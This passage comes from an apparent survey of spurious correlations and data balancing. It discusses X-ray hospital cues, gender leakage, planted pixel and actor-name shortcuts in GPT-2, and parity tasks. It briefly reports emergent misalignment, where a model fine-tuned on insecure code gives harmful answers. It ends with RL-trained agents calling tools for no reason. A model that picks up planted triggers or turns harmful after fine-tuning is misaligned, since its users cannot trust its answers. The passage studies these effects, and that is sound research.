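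In one sense the decision has moved, because the last layer now overrides the earlier votes. But this doesn't mean the middle layers have learned to recognise the animal. Since most forgetting arises at the last layer, at least part of any increase in prediction depth after balancing could come from there. Measuring prediction depth in the mixed networks, with the same balanced images and neighbours throughout, would show how much of the increase requires clean early blocks and how much a clean last layer produces by itself.

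## X-rays and photographs: balanced sets that still carry a correlation

Waterbirds has one cue, which the dataset's makers chose and recorded for every image. Data collected for other purposes may contain several cues, and an experimenter can balance only those that were recorded. A training set can therefore be balanced for one cue while another still predicts the label.

### Hospitals as a cue for disease

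In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a cue that appears only when data from two sources are combined. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as a hospital. About 9.25% of the 192,000 images in one collection, CheXpert, show a pneumothorax, compared with 0.31% of the 100,000 in another, PadChest.

Within either collection, every patient comes from the same hospital, so knowing the hospital cannot help with the diagnosis. In the pooled set, an X-ray from CheXpert is 30 times as likely to show a pneumothorax as one from PadChest, and more than 98% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax come from CheXpert. A network that recognises traces of a hospital's equipment can use them to lower its loss. Unlike a chest drain, these traces appear on the X-rays of both healthy and sick patients.

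The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect one condition at a time, using images from either one hospital or two. They tested both networks on held-out images from the two hospitals and compared worst-group accuracy across four groups: patients with and without the condition at each hospital. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (nine labels, each with 12 ways to add one hospital to another), even though two of the four test groups came from that hospital. When the pooled training set was no larger than the single hospital's, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of cases.

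To balance a pair of hospitals, Compton and colleagues take the one where the condition is rarer and discard images without the condition until it is equally common at both. For pneumothorax in CheXpert and PadChest, this would keep all of the roughly 310 PadChest images with the condition and only about 3,000 of the nearly 100,000 without it.

Balancing improved on the unbalanced pair in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had hurt. But training on the balanced pair beat training on the single hospital in only 33 of those 47, so in the other 14 it would have been better not to add the second hospital. Balancing also lowered accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, probably because it discarded so much data. Balancing helped most when the condition was much more common at one hospital than at the other.

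The figure of 45 out of 47 probably overstates the benefit of balancing. The 47 cases are those where the unbalanced pair did badly, and some of them must have been bad luck that another training run would have corrected anyway. Balancing lowered accuracy in 28 of the full 108 cases. It also raises the overall share of sick patients, from 6.2% to 9.25% in the pneumothorax example. That alone makes a network more likely to predict the disease, which helps if the worst group consists of sick patients. The comparison does not separate this effect from that of removing the correlation. The researchers did not test reweighting.

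They also fitted linear probes for the hospital to the representation just before the last layer. They fitted separate probes to X-rays with and without the disease, so that the probes couldn't use the disease to infer the hospital. The probes identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals whose images the network had never trained on. Probes for the disease reached only 70% to 80% on the same representations. Even very small parts of an image contain traces of the hospital. A network trained to identify which of four hospitals an image came from, using only the central 8 × 8 pixels, was right 73% of the time.

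These probes show how easily a network could use information about which hospital an X-ray came from, but not that it does. Compton and colleagues cite earlier work in which even an untrained network's representations of X-rays tended to cluster by scanner. They don't report separate probes for the networks trained on balanced pairs, so it is unclear whether balancing made the hospital harder to identify from the networks' representations.

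### Gender in photographs

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied photographs of people in two datasets. COCO has labels for objects such as plates and skateboards, and imSitu has labels for activities such as cooking. Both also have labels for gender, which is the cue. The researchers compared how much a network's predictions reveal about gender with how much the true labels reveal.

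1. Train a classifier, called an attacker, to guess a person's gender from the true object or activity labels alone. Its accuracy on held-out images is the dataset leakage. The attacker sees equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would give 50%.
2. Train another attacker to guess gender from the network's outputs for the same objects or activities. Its accuracy is the model leakage, λ_M.
3. Add random errors to the true labels until they are only as accurate as the network's predictions, then measure dataset leakage again. This gives λ_D(a), where a is the network's accuracy, measured by its F1 score (which combines missed labels and false alarms).
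4. Subtract one from the other to get bias amplification:

Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

A positive value means the network's outputs reveal more about gender than equally inaccurate labels whose mistakes are random. The researchers then discarded images until each object or activity appeared about as often with men as with women, and trained new ResNet-50 networks. All figures below except the image counts are percentages or percentage points.

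| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Dataset leakage | 67.72 | 53.15 | 68.26 | 53.99 |
| Dataset leakage with random errors | 60.53 | 52.85 | 56.46 | 53.20 |
| Model leakage | 70.46 | 63.22 | 76.93 | 74.83 |
| Bias amplification | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |
| F1 score | 53.75 | 42.89 | 40.11 | 33.94 |

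After balancing, the true labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the networks' outputs still revealed it. Bias amplification rose slightly on both datasets. Balancing did reduce model leakage, by 7 points on COCO, but amplification did not fall because the leakage expected from the labels dropped by about as much.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks used unlabeled objects. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, so an experimenter can't balance the others directly. In their example, children often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men. The following invented dataset has 100 pictures in each group.

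| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 40 with a child | 20 with a child |
| Not cooking | 20 with a child | 10 with a child |

Women and men cook equally often in the data, but 60 of the 90 pictures with a child show cooking, so a child is a useful cue. A network that predicted cooking whenever it detected a child would label 60 of the 200 women and 30 of the 200 men as cooking, twice as many women as men.

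The explanation is plausible, but these measurements do not establish it. The attackers for model leakage used the network's raw scores, while the attackers for dataset leakage used yes-or-no labels. Raw scores contain more detail, so they could reveal more about gender even if the network's final decisions did not. According to the paper, all models used the original test set, in which gender and objects are still correlated. If the attackers for the balanced networks used those images too, some of the leakage would come from correct predictions.

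The researchers' own remedy was to remove information about gender from the network. A second network learns to predict gender from one of the first network's layers, while the first network minimises

task loss − k · (second network's loss)

where k sets the strength of the penalty. Without any balancing, this cut amplification to 4.57 points on COCO and 6.63 on imSitu, and lowered the F1 score by only 1.2 and 2.3 points. Adding it to balanced data brought amplification down further, to 2.51 and 4.64, but the F1 scores were much lower because there were fewer training images.

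### Planting an unrecorded cue

In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) tested whether a network would pick up a hidden cue from balanced data by adding one. They used COCO photographs of men and women, with and without a sink, and balanced gender and sinks perfectly by including 288 images of each combination. They then set one fixed pixel to the same value in some of the images, choosing more men than women among the images with a sink and more women than men among those without.

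After training a VGG16 network, the researchers tested it on balanced images with and without such pixels.

| Difference in pixel frequency between men and women | Accuracy without pixels | Accuracy with pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 55.3% | 71.2% |
| 10 points | 55.3% | 72.6% |
| 15 points | 54.7% | 74.3% |
| 20 points | 54.5% | 75.0% |

The network had clearly learned to use the pixels, even though the data were fully balanced by gender. It is harder to tell how much gender bias this caused. Even if the network was right about every image with a pixel, more than a third of the test images must have contained one for accuracy to rise from 55% to 71%. Pixels were therefore common in images of both men and women, and most of the gain would probably have occurred even if they had been equally common in both. The researchers do not report a run that tests this. The network had also barely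 learned to recognise sinks, so an easy cue was especially useful.

Tokas and colleagues mainly wanted to compare measures of bias. Their own measure rose from 0.083 to 0.138 as the difference in pixel frequency grew, while their version of Wang and colleagues' amplification measure stayed at zero. The two teams scored their attackers differently, so the zeros cannot be compared directly with the figures for COCO and imSitu. They do show that a leakage score near zero does not guarantee that a network has ignored a hidden cue.

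Language models can also pick up unrecorded properties of their training data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this idea to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Its method needs no label for the unwanted property. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, it removed all the misaligned responses while keeping 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task.

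### When balancing is enough

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out general conditions under which balancing succeeds. With x for the input, y for the label and s for the cue, they define the balanced distribution Q as

Q(x, y, s) = P(x, y, s) · P(y)P(s) / P(y, s)

Weighting each example by this fraction removes the correlation between the label and the cue, while leaving each label and each value of the cue as common as before. The researchers call this joint balancing, to distinguish it from balancing the labels or the cue alone.

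They divide the input into three parts: a core part c, which depends on the label but not on the cue; a part that depends only on the cue; and an entangled part that depends on both. In a photograph of a bear, these could be the animal's shape, the background, and fur whose colour varies with the environment. If two conditions hold in Q, the best model for the balanced data is also the best at every other strength of correlation, and its average loss is the same at each.

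1. The core part contains everything in the input that helps to predict the label: E_Q[y | x] = E_Q[y | c].
2. Among examples with the same label, the core part is independent of the cue.

The guarantee covers only tests where the pairing of label and cue changes and everything else stays the same. It also requires the trained network to come close to the best model, which it may not do if its features are poor.

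If the second condition holds in the original data and groups such as men and women depend only on the cue, a model that uses only the core part also meets three common fairness criteria on the balanced data. Its predictions have the same distribution in every group (demographic parity), including when comparing only people with the same true label (equalised odds). A given prediction also corresponds to the same chance of a positive label in every group (predictive parity).

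Schrouff and colleagues illustrated the conditions with handwritten digits. Small networks had to separate digits below five from the rest, and the top of each image contained red or blue noise. In the test set, the label was not correlated with any cue.

| Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on the test set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour correlated with the label | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
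| Colour balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Colour balanced, second cue left correlated | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, but colour depends on both label and cue | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well when colour was the only cue. In a small network trained from random weights, a linear probe recovered the colour with 99.6% accuracy after correlated training and 48.6%, no better than guessing, after balanced training. On CelebA, a probe for gender still reached 70.9% after balanced training, down from 86.8%.

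The second cue was a green cross whose position correlated with the label. Balancing the colours did not remove that correlation, so the first condition failed. Wang and colleagues suspected the same problem in photographs, and Schrouff and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues as confirming it.

### An entangled feature, with probabilities

Balancing can fail in the entangled case even without a second cue. Schrouff and colleagues give an example in which the input is 1 if either the label or the cue is 1. For X-rays, suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals are sick, so the data is balanced. A shadow appears on an X-ray if the patient is sick or the image comes from hospital B, whose scanner always produces one. The network's only input is whether there is a shadow.

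| Patient | Share of patients | Shadow | Predicted probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | 1/4 | Yes | 2/3 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 1/4 | No | 0 |
| Sick, hospital B | 1/4 | Yes | 2/3 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 1/4 | Yes | 2/3 |

Three quarters of the patients have a shadow, and two thirds of those are sick. The patients without a shadow are all healthy. The best prediction for the probability of disease is therefore 2/3 with a shadow and 0 without one. The average prediction is 2/3 at hospital B and (2/3 + 0) / 2 = 1/3 at hospital A, although half the patients are sick at both. If the network diagnoses disease whenever the probability exceeds one half, it is right about everyone at A but wrong about every healthy patient at B.

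The network would do better if it could recognise the hospital, because it could then rely on the shadow at A and ignore it at B, and its average prediction would be 1/2 at both. This may help explain why Compton and colleagues found that balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Probes also had the most trouble identifying the hospital for this condition, with an accuracy of 93% instead of 99%. A six-point difference for one condition is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the theory they cite.

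In the digit experiment, red noise occurred only with digits below five, because the noise was blue if either the label or the cue indicated blue. In the test set, the colour depended only on the cue, so half the larger digits had red noise. The worst-group accuracy of 0% suggests that the network classified every larger digit with red noise as below five. This test is harsher than the theory assumes, because it changes how the colour is determined as well as how often each colour occurs with each label. In the X-ray example, balancing fails even without such a change.

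### Balancing is not deleting an arrow

A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the simple digit task, the label determines the shape of the digit and a separate cause links the label to the colour. Balancing the data deletes the path linking the colour to the label and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Schrouff and colleagues prove that this need not hold in general, particularly when the input causes the label.

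Suppose readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. Detailed reviews get more votes, and so do reviews of popular products. Here is an invented set of 400 reviews, with 100 of each kind.

| | Detailed review | Short review |
|---|---|---|
| Popular product | 90 helpful | 50 helpful |
| Little-known product | 50 helpful | 10 helpful |

Half the reviews of popular products are detailed, as are half the reviews of little-known ones, so detail and popularity are independent. The smallest groups are the unhelpful reviews of popular products and the helpful reviews of little-known ones, with 60 reviews each. Subsampling every group to 60 makes popularity independent of helpfulness. But on average only 40% of the remaining reviews of popular products are detailed, compared with 60% for little-known products.

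Deleting the arrow from popularity to votes would have left both figures at 50%. Balancing has instead linked the core feature to the cue, which violates the second condition. This link matters if the experimenter also penalises the network for giving different outputs for popular and little-known products. The penalty would not discourage the network from using detail on the original data, but it would on the balanced data, where detail is correlated with popularity.

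Schrouff and colleagues found this effect in Amazon reviews with an artificial cue. On the original data, a strong enough penalty made accuracy nearly constant across correlation strengths. On balanced data, medium penalties made the model less robust, and accuracy was lower overall. Balancing and the penalty can therefore interfere with each other, even though each helps on its own.

### Balancing every word

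In text, almost every word is a potential cue. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that for complex language tasks, all correlations between single words and labels are spurious. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive review by itself, because the context can reverse its meaning. Schwartz and Stanovsky reply in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) that balancing every word would be neither sufficient nor desirable.

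Their argument about sufficiency uses four training texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the two-word phrases, and may then misread "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but the same problem can arise with longer phrases, and at some point the balancing removes what the model should learn. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, the label depends on whether two numbers are equal, so balancing the pairs would give every input both labels equally often and leave nothing to learn. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would do the same.

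Schwartz and Stanovsky question whether balancing is desirable, because people rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out. A reader assumes that somebody who receives a gift is happy, unless the context suggests otherwise. A dataset that balanced happy and unhappy recipients would discourage a model from learning that assumption. They make an exception for social biases, where a default assumption can do harm. As alternatives to balancing, they suggest methods such as training on richer contexts and letting models decline to answer.

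The best reply is that nobody has to balance everything. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) concludes that nearly all words will be correlated with labels, so identifying the correlations that threaten robustness takes knowledge of the subject.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) offers a way to choose, based on whether a model needs the cue for its task. A director's name, such as Spielberg, is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, and balancing works for such cues. But a model needs negation words to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Balancing did not make models perform equally well with and without negation, and removing negation from the representation significantly reduced accuracy. This may be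 another reason why group subsampling helped so little on MultiNLI.

This reply justifies balancing a known, irrelevant cue, but it does not help with cues that nobody has identified. Newer work also supports the concern about losing useful defaults. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned models that process images and text on examples where familiar cues are misleading. The models improved even on cues they had not trained on, but became less accurate on ordinary images. Adding ordinary images to the training set recovered much of that accuracy but reduced the improvement.

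The harm from a correlation also varies with the task. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of fine-tuning language models on data with a spurious correlation of 10% or 90%. The models often, but not always, did worse with the stronger correlation, and no method was best in every case.

### How to notice these failures

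When pooling data from different hospitals creates a cue, comparing accuracy across groups of patients can reveal it. Suppose a disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B. Using the hospital as a cue then raises accuracy for sick patients at A and healthy patients at B, and lowers it for the other two groups. Learning more about the disease itself should not lower accuracy in any group. In 37 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had hurt, Compton and colleagues found that accuracy rose in the groups the cue favours and fell in the others. Checking for this pattern requires a network trained on one hospital alone for comparison, which also shows whether the second hospital is worth adding.

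Objects without labels are harder to find. Tokas and colleagues covered the people in balanced COCO images and mapped which pixels a network used to predict gender. The maps highlighted skis and ski poles, which had no labels in their dataset. Covering the person forces a network to use the surroundings, so some shift towards the background is inevitable, but the maps can suggest which objects to label and balance next. Balancing can also strengthen the correlation between the main label and any others in the dataset, so those correlations are worth checking too. In CelebA, Schrouff and colleagues found the largest increase for black hair, which they considered harmless because it had little correlation with gender.

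They also used CelebA to show how to narrow down the cause when balancing works poorly. A VGG network trained on balanced images had an average accuracy of 83.9% but a worst-group accuracy of only 67.4%. Poor features were one possible cause, so they tried a network pretrained on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy rose to 72.6%, still well below the new average of 87.4%.

Next, they trained on the original data with a penalty that discourages differences in output between men and women with the same hair colour. This kind of penalty had greatly improved worst-group accuracy with entangled digits, but had reduced it to the level of guessing when there was a second cue, apparently because the network switched to that cue. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%, which suggests a second cue, although the standard deviation between runs was 17 points.

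For text, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two tests that need only small edits. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the director's name in a film review, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label, such as adding "not", and checks that the prediction changes. Both are necessary because a model that ignores both names and negation would pass the first test but fail the second.

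## Transformers: early decisions in film reviews, and a task where balance hurts

Language models are transformers, networks that split a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. Every layer updates these lists. Attention heads in each layer move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the tokens it can draw on, then adds a weighted sum of their contents to that token's list. Because each head contributes separately, researchers can look for the heads that carry a cue to the answer.

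### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. They picked the actors arbitrarily and called them "Good" and "Bad". The names appeared in 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3% (the paper also gives this share as 0.03%, which must be a slip).

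For testing, they cut each review to two sentences around an actor's name and made three versions of each excerpt. The table gives accuracy averaged over four training runs.

| | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 30 points on positive reviews and 36 points on negative ones. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even when the names appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and only 80% of each actor's reviews had the usual label, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 4 points. An ordinary test would not reveal these errors, because so few of its reviews would mention either actor.

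Ordinary film reviews may not contain such damaging cues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose cues as small computer programs. They kept the cues that correlated with a label, then edited each one out of the text to see whether a classifier's answer changed. In BERT trained on MultiNLI, 9 of 10 candidate cues passed this test. None did in sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews, including the collection that Eshuijs and colleagues used. But they searched samples of 5,000 texts, and a name that occurs in 0.3% of texts would appear in only about 15 of them, so they could have missed a cue as rare as the planted ones.

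### Finding the heads responsible

To find the heads that respond to a planted name, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, which replaces one part of a network's computation at a time.

1. Run the model on a positive review that contains the Bad actor's name, and record its scores for the two labels.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender, and store the output of every head.
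3. Run it on the first version again, but replace one head's output with the stored one. The change in the scores is that head's direct effect.

They averaged the effects over 200 reviews. The measure was the difference between the two label scores. Apart from a rescaling step, the model computes each score by multiplying the last token's list of numbers by a fixed list for that label. The last token's list is itself a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network, so the same formula can score any single contribution z:

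LD(z) = z · (w_negative − w_positive)

A large positive value means that the contribution pushes the answer towards "negative".

Head 2 in layer 11 had by far the largest effect, followed by two heads in layer 10. The researchers call these three label heads. The layer 11 head gave more weight to the planted name than to a random name, and its output pushed harder towards a label when the planted name was present. Patching one step further back showed that the label heads got their information mostly from the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, and especially from the first one. The model apparently looks up something about the actor in its first layer and stores it with the name, and the label heads later copy it to the last token as a push towards a label.

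To check this account, the researchers transferred only these components' responses to the Bad actor into runs with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the Bad actor's name was present. These components therefore account for a little over half of the name's effect on positive reviews, and about two thirds of its effect on negative reviews, where the name helps.

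GPT-2 processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so what it stores with an actor's name cannot depend on the text that follows. If a review names the Bad actor in its first line and then praises the film, the name pushes the model towards "negative" without taking the praise into account. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision, though "decision" is a little strong because the last token also receives information from the rest of the review, which can outweigh the name. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, the rest of the review still outweighed the name in 54% of the positive reviews.

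### Switching heads off

Eshuijs and colleagues also developed a method that traces a label head's influence on the classification to individual tokens, which helps identify cues and the heads that carry them. A misleading name lowered accuracy by about 30 points on average, and switching off those heads reduced the drop to 6 points with little effect on the model's other classifications. The method required no retraining or balanced data.

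This will not work for every head that attends to a cue. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a head in an image transformer that concentrated on text in the corner of chest X-rays, such as hospital labels, in 123 of 200 images. When they painted over the text, the head gave more weight to the lungs. But when they switched off the same head in a transformer fine-tuned to diagnose X-rays, the diagnosis changed about as often for images where the head had concentrated on the corner (4.9%) as for the others (5.2%). With three such heads switched off, the diagnosis changed for 9.8% of the first group and 11.7% of the second.

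The researchers conclude that other heads carry the same information. But the result would look the same if the diagnosis hardly depended on the text. They first found the head in a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, so it may just respond to high contrast. Attention to a cue is weak evidence that a network uses it, so Eshuijs and colleagues' patching experiments are more convincing than their attention measurements alone.

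### Early in the text, late in the network

A transformer's computation runs along the text and up through the layers, so a decision can be early because it depends on the first few words or because it appears in the first few layers. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a common way to display both directions, the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to every layer and shows the results in a grid of layers and token positions.

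In the film reviews, the cue comes early in the text, but the label heads are in the last two of GPT-2's twelve layers (layers 10 and 11, counting from 0). Prediction depth measures how early in the layers the answer settles. It is the earliest layer from which all probes agree with the final answer. If the last token's representation pointed towards "positive" until layer 9 and the label heads then changed the answer to "negative", the prediction depth would be 10 or 11, close to the maximum, even though the decisive information came from a name near the start. Eshuijs and colleagues did not measure prediction depth, so this is only what their account implies. It suggests that looking for a cluster of low depths, as Murali and colleagues did with images, could miss such a cue.

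*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) measured prediction depth in five language models and found that wrong answers tended to settle slightly later than right ones. The correlation was positive in 97% of cases but below 0.3 in 80% of them, so depth would be a poor way to identify individual mistakes.

The film review study does not include a model trained without the correlation. The closest is a model trained with the names in only 0.01% of the reviews, which is two or three reviews in this training set. The study also doesn't include a balanced set, in which each actor would appear equally often in positive and negative reviews. It therefore can't show whether balancing would remove the label heads, leave them in place but stop them responding to names, or change the first layer instead. The same heads may also carry ordinary evidence, such as the word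 "awful", in a model that has never seen a planted name.

### A task that balanced data made harder

Balancing usually improves accuracy on the minority groups, as it did on Waterbirds and CelebA. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found a task where balancing lowered it. They trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 was odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even.

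For example, the numbers 3, 8, 14, 5 and 7 add up to 37, which is odd, but the largest number is even, so the cue is misleading. Replacing the 5 with a 4 makes the sum even, and the cue is then correct. Changing any of the numbers by one reverses the parity of the sum, so a network learns almost nothing about the label from four of them, whereas the cue depends only on the parity of the largest.

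The researchers varied the share of the 16,384 training examples in which the cue matched the label. They trained each network for 15,000 passes through the data and tested it every 100 passes on 2,048 examples in which the cue was always wrong. A run counted as successful if the network got all 2,048 right in any test. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 30.

| Network | Cue correct in 50% (balanced) | 70% | 90% |
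|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

With two layers and two heads, no network learned the rule from balanced data, while 23 of 30 learned it when the cue was right 90% of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, and neither can the amount of data, since every training set was the same size. In the one-layer, one-head networks, a stronger correlation did more harm, which is the more familiar pattern. At 90%, all 30 of them still relied on the cue at the end of training.

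### Shortcut saturation

Chou and Hoang propose an explanation they call shortcut saturation. It concerns the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the loss.

1. When the cue is right in 90% of the examples, the network learns it quickly.
2. The network now classifies the majority examples correctly and with confidence. Their loss is close to zero, so they produce almost no gradient.
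3. It classifies the minority examples confidently and wrongly, so each of them produces a large gradient.
4. The minority examples now dominate the training signal. In a network with enough capacity, they drive the formation of a second mechanism that computes the true rule.
5. With balanced data, the cue is right only half the time, so the network never learns it. Neither group's gradient shrinks, the two remain about equal, and nothing pushes the network towards the rule.

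The researchers suggest that a one-layer network gets stuck at step 3 because the cue and the rule compete for the same weights.

They measured the gradients from two held-out sets of equal size, one where the cue was always right and one where it was always wrong. The table gives the size of the gradient from the second set divided by the size of the gradient from the first, at the end of training. The bottom row is a calculation, explained below.

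| | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 1.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| Two layers, two heads | 1.0 | 2.6 | 16.8 |
| Ratio at which the groups' gradients are equal in training | 1.0 | 2.3 | 9.0 |

These ratios compare equal numbers of examples, but a training set with a 90% correlation has nine majority examples for every minority one. A ratio of 9 therefore means the two groups contribute equally in training. We would also expect this ratio from a network that has learned only the cue. Such a network does best by giving the cue's answer a probability of 0.9. With the usual loss, an example's push on the scores is proportional to the probability given to the wrong answer, which is 0.1 for a majority example and 0.9 for a minority one. In 1,000 examples, the majority contributes 900 × 0.1 = 90 and the minority 100 × 0.9 = 90.

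The one-layer networks fit this almost exactly. Their ratio was 8.8, and their two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions, so they cancelled out and training stalled. In the two-layer networks the minority did dominate, but by a factor of about 16.8 / 9 = 1.9 instead of 16.8. The 16.8 ratio also varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.7. The researchers measured it at the end of training, when most of these networks had already learned the rule, so it can't show that the imbalance came before the learning.

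### Which links are only correlations

Chou and Hoang state that their evidence for the mechanism is correlational and leave direct interventions to later work. At a correlation of 90%, the successful two-layer, two-head networks ended with 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% in the unsuccessful ones. Only in the successful networks had the gradients from the two groups of training examples stopped opposing each other. Both differences could be results of learning the rule rather than causes of it.

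Some of these signs mean little by themselves. In 28 of the 30 balanced runs with two layers and two heads, the gradients stopped opposing each other, and in 23 of them at least one head began to help with both kinds of test example, but none of the 30 networks learned the rule.

There is also a theoretical difficulty. By Qiu et al.'s formula, once a network relies on a cue that is right 90% of the time, the gradient for learning the core feature is only 0.36 times what it would be with balanced data. The same sums show why. A change that favours the true rule helps every example, so the two groups' pushes towards it add up to 90 + 90 = 180 per 1,000 examples. The total is 500 for an untrained network on balanced data, which gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Relying on the cue therefore increases the minority's share of the push towards the true rule but reduces the total.

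Qiu et al. also trained networks on parity tasks and found the opposite of Chou and Hoang's result: stronger correlations delayed learning of the core feature. The delay was small up to a threshold and grew steeply beyond it, but the networks eventually learned the core feature even at 99% correlation. Qiu et al. used fully connected networks and fresh data throughout. Perhaps more importantly, their cue and core feature depended on separate parts of the input, so learning the cue did not help the network learn the core feature.

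In Chou and Hoang's task, the largest number is one of the five in the sum. A network has to learn which numbers are odd both to use the cue and to work out the parity of the sum. Chou and Hoang measured how well the heads' outputs separated odd from even numbers, with a highest possible score of 0.87. In two-layer, two-head networks trained at 90%, the score was 0.80 at the point where the cue was strongest, compared with 0.29 at the corresponding point in the balanced runs.

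The cue may therefore have helped because the network learned part of the rule from it, whatever happened to the gradients afterwards. That can't be the whole explanation, because the one-layer, one-head networks scored 0.74 at the same stage and still failed. One test would be to give a two-layer network a ready-made code for odd and even, then train it on balanced data. If it learned the rule, the cue's main contribution would have been the code. The gradients would be a more likely explanation if it still failed.

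### How far the result reaches

The researchers repeated the experiment with three other tasks. When the cue was the parity of the first number instead of the largest, the two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 0, 20 and 23 of 30 runs. In another task, the networks had to find the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, and the cue was the remainder of the first number. An uninformative cue is right a third of the time in this task, and no two-layer network succeeded when the cue was right that often. With two heads, 27 of 30 two-layer networks succeeded when the cue was right in 50% of the examples, and 28 of 30 when it was right in 15%. A cue that is right 15% of the time is still informative, because a network can use it to rule out an answer.

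The advantage of two layers is less general. When the cue was the remainder of the largest number, the one-layer, one-head networks did best, with 15 successes out of 30 at a 50% match. No two-layer version had more than 8. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this and call it the clearest limit on their claim about capacity.

All these tasks are artificial, and the networks are tiny, with one or two layers and 64 numbers per token. The rule is also unusually hard to learn without help, because a balanced training set here is much like one drawn at random, and parity on random inputs is known to be hard for gradient-based training. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) cites earlier work showing that various networks learn parity more easily from biased inputs, such as strings of bits with more of one value than the other. But biased inputs alone are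 not enough. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023), fully connected networks fitted strongly biased training data almost perfectly but still made errors on unbiased inputs. These studies skewed the inputs instead of their relation to a cue, but they make it less surprising that a skewed training set can help with parity.

An easier version of the main task, with numbers from 0 to 10, supports this reading. The two-layer, two-head networks learned the rule in all 10 runs at every correlation, including 50%. Balancing the data hurt these networks only when they could not learn the rule from balanced data. Bird photographs are different, since networks learn to recognise birds from balanced images without help from the background.

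A run counts as a success if the network gets every test example right at a single check, even if it later goes back to the cue. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks succeeded at 90%, but 15 of those went back to the cue and only 6 kept the rule. Some successful networks also went back to the cue with weaker weight decay. To benefit from a temporary success, a developer would have to stop training at the right moment, which requires a labelled test set where the cue is misleading.

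Chou and Hoang did not test group reweighting, group DRO or subsampling. Their balanced sets are the same size as the others, while subsampling a real dataset would also shrink it. They also did not test correlations above 90%. The benefit must end at some point, because at 100% there would be no minority examples left and the cue would fit the training data perfectly.

### Agents that search for no reason

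In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a cue that affects what a language model does before it answers. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web, which helps with the factual questions, or run Python code, which helps with the mathematics. They rewarded correct final answers, so an unnecessary search did not reduce the reward as long as the answer was right.

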